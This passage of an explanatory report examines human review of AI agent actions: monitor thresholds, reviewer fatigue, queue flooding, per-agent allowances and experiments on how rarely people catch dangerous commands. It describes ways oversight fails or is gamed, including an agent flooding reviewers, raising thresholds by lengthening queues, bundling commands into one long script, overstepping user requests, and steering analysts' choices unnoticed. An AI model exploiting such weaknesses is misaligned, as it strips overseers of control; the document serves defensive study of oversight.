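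Dangerous actions that the quick filter misses never reach the careful check or the reviewers, so the filter should lean towards flagging, as Anthropic's does. Even so, the filter in the example misses 0.66 dangerous actions a day.

### Reversible actions

Reversibility changes the ranking because it reduces the harm a review can prevent. Two flagged actions might each do $10,000 of damage if nobody corrected them. One permanently deletes data that has no backup, and the other edits a configuration file under version control, where restoring the old text costs $50. If there is a 90% chance that someone notices the bad edit in time, its expected harm is 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $10,000, or $1,045.

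If the deletion and the edit are equally likely to be dangerous, the deletion is worth almost ten times as much review time. It would still come first if it had a 0.3% chance of being dangerous and the edit had a 2% chance, but a monitor that ranked by probability alone would put the edit first.

Letting a reversible edit run before its review also avoids delay. The chance that the review prevents harm, $q$, stays high while the edit can still be reversed and then falls to nearly zero.

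### When unreviewed actions do not run

The rules so far assume that an action runs if nobody reviews it. If the system refuses unreviewed actions instead, dangerous ones are already stopped, so a reviewer can only help by releasing harmless ones. If refusing a harmless action causes a loss $B$, a perfect review is worth $(1-p)B$ before subtracting the value of the reviewer's time. Reviewers should then start with the flagged actions that are most likely to be harmless and whose refusal would cause the largest loss. This may be close to the reverse of the order they would use if unreviewed actions ran.

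Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting a person equals the expected gain from the cases where their answer changes what the system does. A reviewer can have a lot of information that the monitor lacks and still add nothing, if that information would not change the best action.

Shah and colleagues showed this with an AI model that reads chest X-rays and five radiologists, each judging five conditions. When missed findings and false alarms counted equally, radiologists who added more information also tended to improve decisions more. The researchers then kept the same readings and model but made a false alarm count five times as much as a missed finding, so that the system would act only when the estimated probability of the condition was above five-sixths. They estimated that in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist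 and condition, the radiologist's reading no longer changed the best action in any case.

For agents, the organisation could let the monitor choose the fallback with the lower expected loss for each action. It would refuse an action when $pH$ is greater than $(1-p)B$, that is, when $p$ exceeds $B/(B+H)$. With $10,000 of harm and $50 lost for each harmless action refused, the boundary is about 0.5%. The average action flagged under the strict setting has a 2% chance of being harmful, so the monitor would refuse it, and reviewing it would be worth about $49 instead of $203. Reviews would prevent the largest loss for actions near the boundary, where the monitor's choice is most uncertain.

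### Assigning cases to particular reviewers

A team's reviewers differ in what they are good at, so the organisation also has to decide who gets which flag. The field that studies this is called learning to defer, and much of it assumes that a person is always free to take a case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, drop that assumption. Their method, DeCCaF, works in three steps:

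1. A classifier estimates the chance that a case, such as an application for a bank account, is fraudulent.
2. A second model learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case.
3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, maximising the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The training in the first two steps gives more weight to costlier errors.

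Assigning the whole batch together matters because the best analyst for one case may be the only good analyst for another. A system that assigns cases one at a time can fill that analyst's day before it reaches the case that only they can handle well.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts. In one scenario, assigning cases at random led to errors as costly as 4.0 missed frauds per 100 cases. An earlier method, which sends each case to the best analyst with capacity left, reduced this to 3.6, and DeCCaF reduced it to 3.4. Across six scenarios, DeCCaF reduced error costs by an average of 8.4% and clearly beat the earlier method in five.

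These gains are modest and come from simulated analysts. The tests gave each analyst and the classifier roughly a tenth of the cases, so they do not help decide how many cases people should see. Alves and colleagues warn that the most skilled analysts could get the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. They suggest also giving everyone some random cases. Their simulated analysts do not get worse with a heavier workload, whereas *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human performance that changes as work accumulates.

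More recently, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that the best policy takes each person's or model's expected accuracy on a case, subtracts a shadow price for their time, and assigns the case to whichever has the highest result. With one expert and one model, the expert should get the cases where they improve most on the model. These may not be the cases the expert is most likely to get right, since the model may also get those right.

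*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue. Its rule sends a case to an expert when the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the combined loss from the review and the future waiting the case would cause. The threshold for review therefore changes with the backlog.

Ranking has limits when agents can do something else while they wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that send questions to one person. While waiting, an agent can continue with other parts of its task or search for the answer itself, and it withdraws the question if it finds one. In this setting, no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on all the others. The paper proposes a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated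 cases, its average cost was 18–31% lower than that of three standard rules. Review flags are simpler when the agent has to stop until it gets an answer, but an agent with other work to do has the same choices as the agents in the study.

### When harms and probabilities are guesses

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows the numbers it depends on, and even the labels are disputed. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers, label 125 agent actions as safe, needing approval or blocked. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Turan also chose to count a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, and acknowledges that this ratio is why the policy with the lowest total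 loss escalated almost everything.

With unlimited reviewers, the best setting in the running example also depends on the guess about harm. The sensitive setting raises 8,100 flags that the strict setting doesn't, and about one of them is a dangerous action. If a dangerous action does $10,000 of harm, reviewing one of these flags prevents $1.28 of harm on average, which is less than the $3 the review costs. At $100,000, it prevents $12.84. The break-even point is about $23,000, so the organisation should use the strict setting with two reviewers if it expects less harm than that, and the sensitive setting with 36 if it expects more.

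With only two reviewers, the same change in the guess hardly affects what they should review. They should still start with the strict setting's 408 flags, and at $100,000 they would use their 72 spare reviews on the rest. But the shadow price of their time rises from zero to about $5 a minute, or $295 an hour after wages and delay, which is a reason to hire more reviewers.

An action flagged by the strict setting is about 160 times as likely to be dangerous as one of the other flagged actions, so the order of the two groups would hold even if the organisation had guessed the harm ten times too high for one group and ten times too low for the other. The miss rates are also uncertain, because Anthropic measured them on only 52 real dangerous actions. If the strict setting missed 30%, two reviewers would still find 7 dangerous actions a day, while random picking under the sensitive setting would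 find at most 0.6 even if that setting missed nothing. With a base rate of 1 or 100 dangerous actions a day, reviewers would still find about sixteen times as many under the strict setting as under the sensitive one.

Guesses about harm matter more within the strict setting's 408 flags, where the monitor is less useful for telling actions apart. Suppose a single reviewer can read 240 of the flags. Half of the 408 flagged actions are irreversible, with a guessed harm of $10,000 each, and half are reversible, with a guessed harm of $1,000 each. Actions in both halves are equally likely to be dangerous. The reviewer therefore reads all 204 irreversible actions, then 36 reversible ones. The table shows how much harm this prevents per day under different assumptions about the true harm.

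| True harm, irreversible / reversible | Ranked by the guess | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 / $1,000 | $42,200 | $26,900 |
| $3,000 / $1,000 | $13,200 | $9,800 |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | $4,900 | $4,900 |
| $1,000 / $10,000 | $11,500 | $26,900 |

Overstating the difference between the two groups does no harm here. The ranking does worse than random order only if the guess reverses the groups. Park and colleagues found similar robustness when they randomly changed their guesses about how easily reviewers could correct each type of error. Their ranking still beat the risk-only ranking in every trial when the guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by up to 0.1, and in 84% of trials when they changed by up to 0.3.

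Errors in the probabilities don't matter if all flagged actions would do the same harm and the errors leave the order unchanged. When the harms differ, the size of each probability matters too. On a set of medical exam questions, Saketos and colleagues found that a model's confidence barely predicted its accuracy. A policy that treated this confidence as a true probability incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best policy that learned from expert answers.

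A system that learns from reviews gets feedback only on the cases it sends to a person. If a few early reviews wrongly make one kind of case look safe, the system stops sending that kind and gets no further reviews that could correct the error. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. Their method takes more expert time at the start and assumes that the experts are always right.

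## Simulations: tired reviewers and deliberate overload

The calculations so far assume that reviewers are as accurate on the last flag of the day as on the first. If accuracy falls as flags accumulate, an unnecessary flag takes two minutes of a reviewer's time and also makes them a little less accurate on every flag that follows. A monitor that flags more could then let more harm through. Researchers have studied this mainly in simulations, and their results depend heavily on how fast they assume reviewers tire.

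### Reviewers who tire

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* drops Alves and colleagues' assumption that each analyst's accuracy is fixed. Its method, FALCON, counts the cases it has sent to the expert and models the expert's accuracy as a function of that count. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to send, within limits on the expert's share of the work, and accounts for how each case will tire the expert for later ones.

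The benefit depends on how much the expert tires. In one test, FALCON and four earlier methods classified photographs with the help of a simulated expert, and the researchers averaged accuracy over every possible split of the work. When the expert tired quickly, FALCON averaged 72.4% and the best earlier method 67.4%. When the expert stayed accurate, the gap was less than one percentage point. In these simulations, every case is equally tiring, and the expert recovers only between sessions.

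Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use the expert's actual record instead of an assumed curve. They simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time as it did for three real image annotators. Their system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. Most of the gain came from learning each annotator's usual pattern in training, and withholding all feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

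However, the system has the expert's results only for cases it sends them. If it rarely sends any, it cannot detect that the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending a case just to check. Both methods also protect a tired expert by letting the AI decide more cases. This is a problem for agent oversight, because monitors flag actions that they should not decide on alone.

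### When flagging more catches less

Turan brings a tiring reviewer into the oversight of agents, and credits the idea to FALCON. The simulation uses the 125 agent actions described earlier, which Turan deliberately weighted towards hard cases. By Turan's own labels, 42 are safe, 52 need approval and 31 should be blocked. A language model gives each action that simple rules cannot settle a risk score from 0 to 100, and actions above a threshold go to a person. Turan assigns these costs to the possible outcomes:

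| Label | Action runs unreviewed | Action goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

These costs are one reason why the lowest-cost policy for a reviewer who never tires was to escalate almost everything. The other reason is that the scores separated dangerous actions from safe ones so poorly that catching every dangerous action meant flagging nearly every safe one too.

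Turan then assumes that the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of $C$ reviews and gets worse after that. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, then their catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review. From the 65th review onwards, they catch one in five.

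The fatigue results show the share of dangerous actions that get through, either because the monitor lets them run or because the tired reviewer approves them. These results do not use the cost table.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to flag | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
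| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, flagging everything lets through more danger than flagging about two-thirds of the actions. Even the best policy overloads the reviewer, because a tired reviewer still catches some dangerous actions that would otherwise go through. With a capacity of 25, it sends the reviewer 80 actions.

The result depends on the order of review. Lowering the threshold adds flags on actions that are less likely to be dangerous. In Turan's simulation these are mixed in with the others, so the reviewer is more tired on reaching the serious ones. If the reviewer could read the riskiest flags first, the extra ones would come last and could not make the earlier reviews worse, so flagging more would never reduce the number of dangerous actions caught. In practice, agents raise flags throughout the day and often wait for an answer, so reviewers can only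 partly follow that order.

If Turan's curve with a capacity of 25 is applied to the running example, two reviewers who read 204 flags each would catch about 3 of the day's 8 flagged dangerous actions, instead of all 8 as in the earlier calculations. Keeping everyone within capacity would take 17 reviewers.

### How far to trust the curve

Turan states that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that the benefit of flagging less follows from it. No human reviewers took part. AI personas stood in for human labellers, and their majority verdict matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time. Every result uses the same 125 actions, two-thirds of which count as dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 in the running example. Many of the dangerous ones only needed approval, so a careful person might have let some of them run.

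The curve is also very steep, with Turan's reviewer losing two percentage points per review once past capacity. In the study of mammogram readers that FALCON's developers used to check it against real behaviour, the detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row, or about an eighth of a point per reading. If Turan's reviewer declined like the mammogram readers, flagging all 125 actions would let through about 29% of the danger, while a perfect monitor that flagged only the 83 dangerous actions would let through 27%. Flagging less could therefore gain two points at most, and a real monitor would probably lose more than that by missing dangerous actions.

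People who click through routine approvals may decline faster than people who read mammograms, so the comparison doesn't refute Turan. But it does mean that an organisation would have to measure how fast its own reviewers decline to know whether it should flag less. Turan's formula also counts reviews without regard to time, so in the formula 65 reviews in an hour are as tiring as 65 in a week.

A little evidence from outside these simulations supports selective review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 comparison in which sending only selected cases to people improved detection of covert misbehaviour by about 15% over sending every case, at the same 1% false positive rate. The guide cautions that this is one comparison at one setting.

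### Flooding

A reviewer who gets worse with each flag is vulnerable to anyone who can raise the number of flags. Turan compares two policies for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 flags, one that flags 88% of routine actions and one that flags 26%. By the formula, the reviewer starts to make mistakes after about 28 routine actions under the first policy and about 96 under the second. Flagging less delays the mistakes, but with enough extra load the reviewer ends up approving four in five dangerous actions under either policy.

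The comparison is also biased in favor of the selective policy. The dangerous action never gets through while the reviewer is fresh, which means that both policies always flag it in the simulation. In reality, a monitor with a higher threshold is more likely to let such an action run without review.

Overload itself is well documented in security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible intrusions. Turan cites a peer-reviewed survey, *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (Tariq and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that attackers can use the volume of alerts to exhaust analysts. A more recent survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large site related to real attacks. In the running example, the share of flags that are real is 200 times higher.

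The more recent survey measures alert fatigue by the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The evidence for falling accuracy is weaker than the evidence for high volumes and backlogs because it comes mainly from what analysts and other practitioners report. Analysts cope with overload by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity, or trusting the severity score a tool assigns. These habits leave blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit.

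### An allowance for each agent

One defence is to limit how many flags any one source can add to the queue. Naito proposes a similar limit, called Flow-by-Flow, for patent offices, courts and journals. Each submitter gets an allowance per period, and every submission beyond it carries an extra cost. The institution also caps the total time its reviewers spend. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv introduced a simple version of the allowance, limiting each submitter to two submissions a month.

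In the running example, suppose 100 agents share the review queue and each raises about four flags a day. An allowance of eight flags per agent per day would rarely affect normal work. If flags were independent, about two agents would exceed it on an average day, although bursts would make this more common. Now suppose one agent malfunctions or is manipulated and raises 300 flags in a day. Without an allowance, the queue receives about 700 flags, but two reviewers can read only 480. With the allowance, it receives about 412, and the organisation can hold or refuse the rest without asking a reviewer.

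Naito proves what a cap on review time does and does not guarantee. Let $K$ be the review hours available each day, $A_t$ the hours needed for the flags admitted on day $t$, and $Q_t$ the backlog in hours. Then

$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\ Q_t + A_t - K)$$

Reviewers never work more than $K$ hours, however many flags arrive, so the backlog stays bounded only if admissions are also limited. If admitted work exceeds capacity by at most $B$ hours in total over any run of days, the backlog never exceeds its starting size plus $B$. If admitted work averages more than $K$, the backlog grows without limit. As the backlog of flagged agent actions grows, more and more flags reach the time-out rule.

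Naito would plot workload against errors in an institution's own records and set the cap below the point where errors start to rise. For agents, this would replace Turan's assumed capacity with a measured one. Breaks, rotations, planted test cases and audits help when a reviewer is already past that point. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that these measures don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time, so they keep working as that judgement declines.

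An allowance is easy to evade if a new account comes with a new allowance. Naito therefore ties it to a verified person and requires that person to spend time on each excess submission separately. An organisation could similarly count flags from an agent and all its sub-agents against the team that started them, and have that team confirm each excess request before it enters the shared queue.

Adding a burden to each submission, such as a required wait, mainly deters people who rely on volume. In Naito's example, a submission is worth 10,000 to someone whose time is worth 30 an hour, and its complexity doubles the required wait. The basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter them. Anyone with a single, very valuable action to get through would accept the burden, so a firm limit is safer for agents.

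Naito also warns that submitters respond to a limit on the number of submissions by putting more into each one. An agent could do the same by combining many commands in one long script, which raises a single flag but takes much longer to review. An allowance of review minutes would deal with this better than an allowance of flags.

### Slowing agents and merging flags

An organisation can pause its own agents, whereas benefit offices could not tell people to stop applying when claims surged in the pandemic. Reid and colleagues recommend slowing or pausing agents when the load on reviewers is too high. They also list signs to watch for: the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each request, how often reviewers overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. Several of these can get worse while the queue still looks short, because a reviewer who approves everything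 in five seconds has no backlog.

It is better to pause the agents producing the excess first, and then low-priority ones if the queue is still too long, because pausing every agent would let one faulty agent stop everyone's work. Agents should pause at a safe point, not halfway through a task.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes using the agent's mandate to limit the rate of requests to people. When requests exceed the limit, the system either narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope reduces the reviewers' load, but requiring a second approver adds to it. If every flag in the running example needed two approvals, two people who can do 480 reviews a day would face 816.

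Merging duplicate flags reduces the load without slowing any agent. If a broken tool leads fifty agents to attempt the same action, a reviewer can examine the cause once instead of fifty times. In the CT0 replay of security alerts described earlier, each group held about 34 alerts on average. But most research on combining related alerts uses public benchmarks or simulated attacks, so it provides little evidence of how well this works in a real centre.

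Merging flags is also risky, because one careless approval could let through a dangerous action along with the harmless ones it resembles. The system in *Law at the Speed of AI* avoids this by making each approval valid for one exactly specified action. A compromise is to let reviewers read merged flags but have each approval cover only actions with identical commands, targets and permissions. A refusal can safely cover a wider group if blocking a harmless action does little harm.

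### A threshold that rises with load

Another response to a long queue is to raise the monitor's threshold automatically until reviewers have time for all the flags. This is sensible on an ordinary busy day, and it is what the shadow price in the previous section does. But it also lets anyone who can lengthen the queue raise the threshold. An action that the monitor would flag on a quiet day would then run unreviewed. It wouldn't appear among the expired flags, so nobody would know to check it afterwards. Analysts who suppress whole classes of alerts when overloaded create the same weakness manually.

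The shadow price only partly protects the review of the most harmful actions. If a flood pushes the price of reviewer time from zero to $100 a minute, the threshold for reviewing an action that would do $10,000 of harm rises from a 0.03% chance of danger to about 2%. For an action that would do $1 million of harm, it rises from 0.0003% to 0.02%. The threshold for the more harmful action is still low, but it has risen by the same factor, and a larger flood would raise it further.

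A fixed floor prevents this tactic from working in the worst cases. The organisation lists actions that always need human review, such as deleting backups or sending large payments, and the monitor flags them regardless of their score or the length of the queue. If nobody reviews an action in time, the system refuses it. The list should be based on what each action does, because scores can be wrong or manipulated. Reid and colleagues similarly keep human review for irreversible and high-impact actions, while automated rules handle low-risk, reversible ones.

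The floor only works if someone alert is available to review irreversible actions. Moving them to the front of a shared queue shortens their wait, but the person who reads them may already have read 150 other flags. Reserving a reviewer for them avoids this but weakens review of the other flags. Suppose 41 of the 408 daily flags concern irreversible actions, and one of the two reviewers reads nothing else. By Turan's curve with a capacity of 25, that reviewer would catch 93% of the dangerous actions among them, compared with 37% if both reviewers shared all the flags. The other reviewer would have 367 flags and time for only 240, and the share of other dangerous actions caught would fall from 37% to 23%.

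Whether reserving a reviewer for irreversible actions is worthwhile depends on how much harm each type of action does. If flags of both types are equally likely to be dangerous, the shared queue catches more dangerous actions, about 3.1 a day instead of 2.5. But if an irreversible action does $10,000 of harm and a reversible one $1,000, reserving a reviewer prevents about $9,500 of harm a day, compared with $5,900 for the shared queue. With a gentler fatigue curve, this advantage would shrink and could disappear, because the reserved reviewer would be idle most of the day while other flags expired.

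An agent can also overwhelm a floor if it can raise any number of flags for grave actions. Each agent's allowance therefore has to cover these flags too, and any actions beyond it have to be refused rather than allowed to run. A long list of grave actions would recreate the overload, so the organisation has to keep the list short enough for the reserved reviewer to read every flag carefully, even on a bad day.

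## Experiments: how often people catch a dangerous action

Turan's simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at the start of the day and starts missing some later. Real people may do much worse from the start. In the largest experiment on approval prompts, which Anthropic ran before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even early in a session.

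### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and answered approval prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

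Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that it allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
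| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the monitor or the tester could stop a command, together they would stop 943, which raises detection only from the monitor's 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the monitor's. The commands that the monitor missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a person is a weaker backup than the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% suggests.

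People help even less when they can overrule the monitor, as they can in the running example. The monitor and these testers would then have stopped only the 137 commands (13%) that both caught.

Anthropic gives no figures for harmless commands in this experiment, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false positive rate in the running example comes from separate data. The dangerous commands were also easier to catch than real ones, at least for the monitor, which missed 11% of them, compared with 17% of the real dangerous actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

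### The fall after fifty prompts

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to catch.

The testers lost about 70% of their initial catch rate. By comparison, Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 loses half by the 50th review, and the mammogram readers lost about 15% over 100 readings. Turan's curve may therefore understate the decline for approval prompts.

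Even so, the decline explains few of the misses. If every tester had kept refusing 17% of the commands, they would have refused about 179 instead of 143, and would still have approved 874. An organisation would gain very little by giving such people shorter sessions.

Fatigue may not explain the decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If the prompt always came near the middle of a session, for example, only testers with long sessions saw it after 50 others. People who approve without reading get through more prompts, so the late group could have included more careless testers from the start. A better test would choose the position at random in advance and compare only testers who continued past 50 prompts.

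### Whether the testers were unusually careless

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a bad command in a test environment would have done them no harm. They might well have read the prompts more carefully on a computer that held their own work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

Developers don't seem to be very careful with their own work either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were no more careful. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't measure how often developers catch dangerous actions, but it makes it less likely that the artificial setting explains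 the whole result.

People may approve some dangerous actions more because of uninformative prompts than because of inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and 31 of them involve prompts that showed a command without its effects. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, so unclear prompts alone can't explain why testers approved them. But people who find prompts uninformative may stop reading them.

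Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product that contains the monitor and published the experiment to justify the new default. The comparison is fair for that decision, because the alternative for most users was to click through prompts while coding. Anthropic did not test people whose whole job is to review flags, so the comparison is much weaker evidence about them.

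### Rare targets and long watches

Psychologists have long studied how well people search for things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, a simplified version of screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up on each picture sooner when tools were rarer.

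A monitor should therefore make its reviewers more accurate, because dangerous actions are much more common among its flags than among all actions.

Some misses in such experiments are slips. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect of rarity largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, although later experiments found that it persisted for some kinds of target. A reviewer who presses "approve" by reflex could benefit from having a few seconds to undo it.

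People also miss more signals during long watches. In Norman Mackworth's experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move around a clock face in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a miss rate of 86%. Wolfe's volunteers still found 70% of the rarest tools, and Mackworth's watchers reported over 70% of the double steps at the end of two hours. Neither group had another task, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task that the prompts kept interrupting. If divided attention is the main reason for the difference, dedicated reviewers could do much better than the testers.

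Rest should cure the tiredness that builds up within a session, but a habit of approving can last for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of reviewers' reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

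The agents may also have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their code. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not rule this out. They think habit is more likely, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would probably write fewer comments too.

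### Experiments in which people caught more

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found much higher catch rates than Anthropic did. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as deleting an old timesheet or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

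A second group saw only the 10 actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all 7 that went too far. People in this group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the group that saw everything, but they blocked only 53.9% of the actions that went too far. With 34 and 44 people in the two groups, the difference in blocking rates could easily be chance.

Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call. Excluding that action, the people who saw every prompt blocked 68% of the remaining actions.

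Yan also tested a remedy in which people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still led to prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action. Some people in the rules group were recruited later and not randomly assigned, which makes the comparison a little weaker.

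Showing people better evidence looks more promising. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In one case, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains raw invoice rows.

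Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
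| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the first, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only six percentage points. Reviewers were therefore better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, not just refusing more often. It is worth checking which of these happened whenever supervision seems to work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), for example, people who supervised agents on manipulative websites did better largely because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected.

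Most of the gain came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of linking the facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the display that linked them reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. A neater display can also mislead reviewers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of showing an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

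Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. When the defective code still passed the automatic checks, people fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

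In the same experiment, an obvious failure may have kept people alert only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one problem-free task came in between. The second number comes from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the difference holds up, a team that plants test items to keep reviewers alert would need to plant them often. The effect of feedback may last longer, since the fix rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Practice could explain some of that rise.

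The best result with professionals comes from Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested an AI agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report and explains its verdict on each. Security analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Both the sorting and the explanations contributed. However, Microsoft was testing its own product, and sorting the queue can inflate the number of threats found per minute, because an analyst can score well without reaching the threats near the bottom.

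### When reviewers adopt the agent's view

Explanations can also persuade people to make choices they would not otherwise have made. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of this at Anthropic. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference had about an hour with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it. They had to make four choices between defensible methods. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

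For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option to analysts who did not know about the coin flip. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean that the agent had no influence.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier choices shaped the result behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the analytical choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

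Few analysts gave any sign of this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, reports a similar result from an older experiment with estate agents. A manipulated asking price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed students', but they largely denied it.

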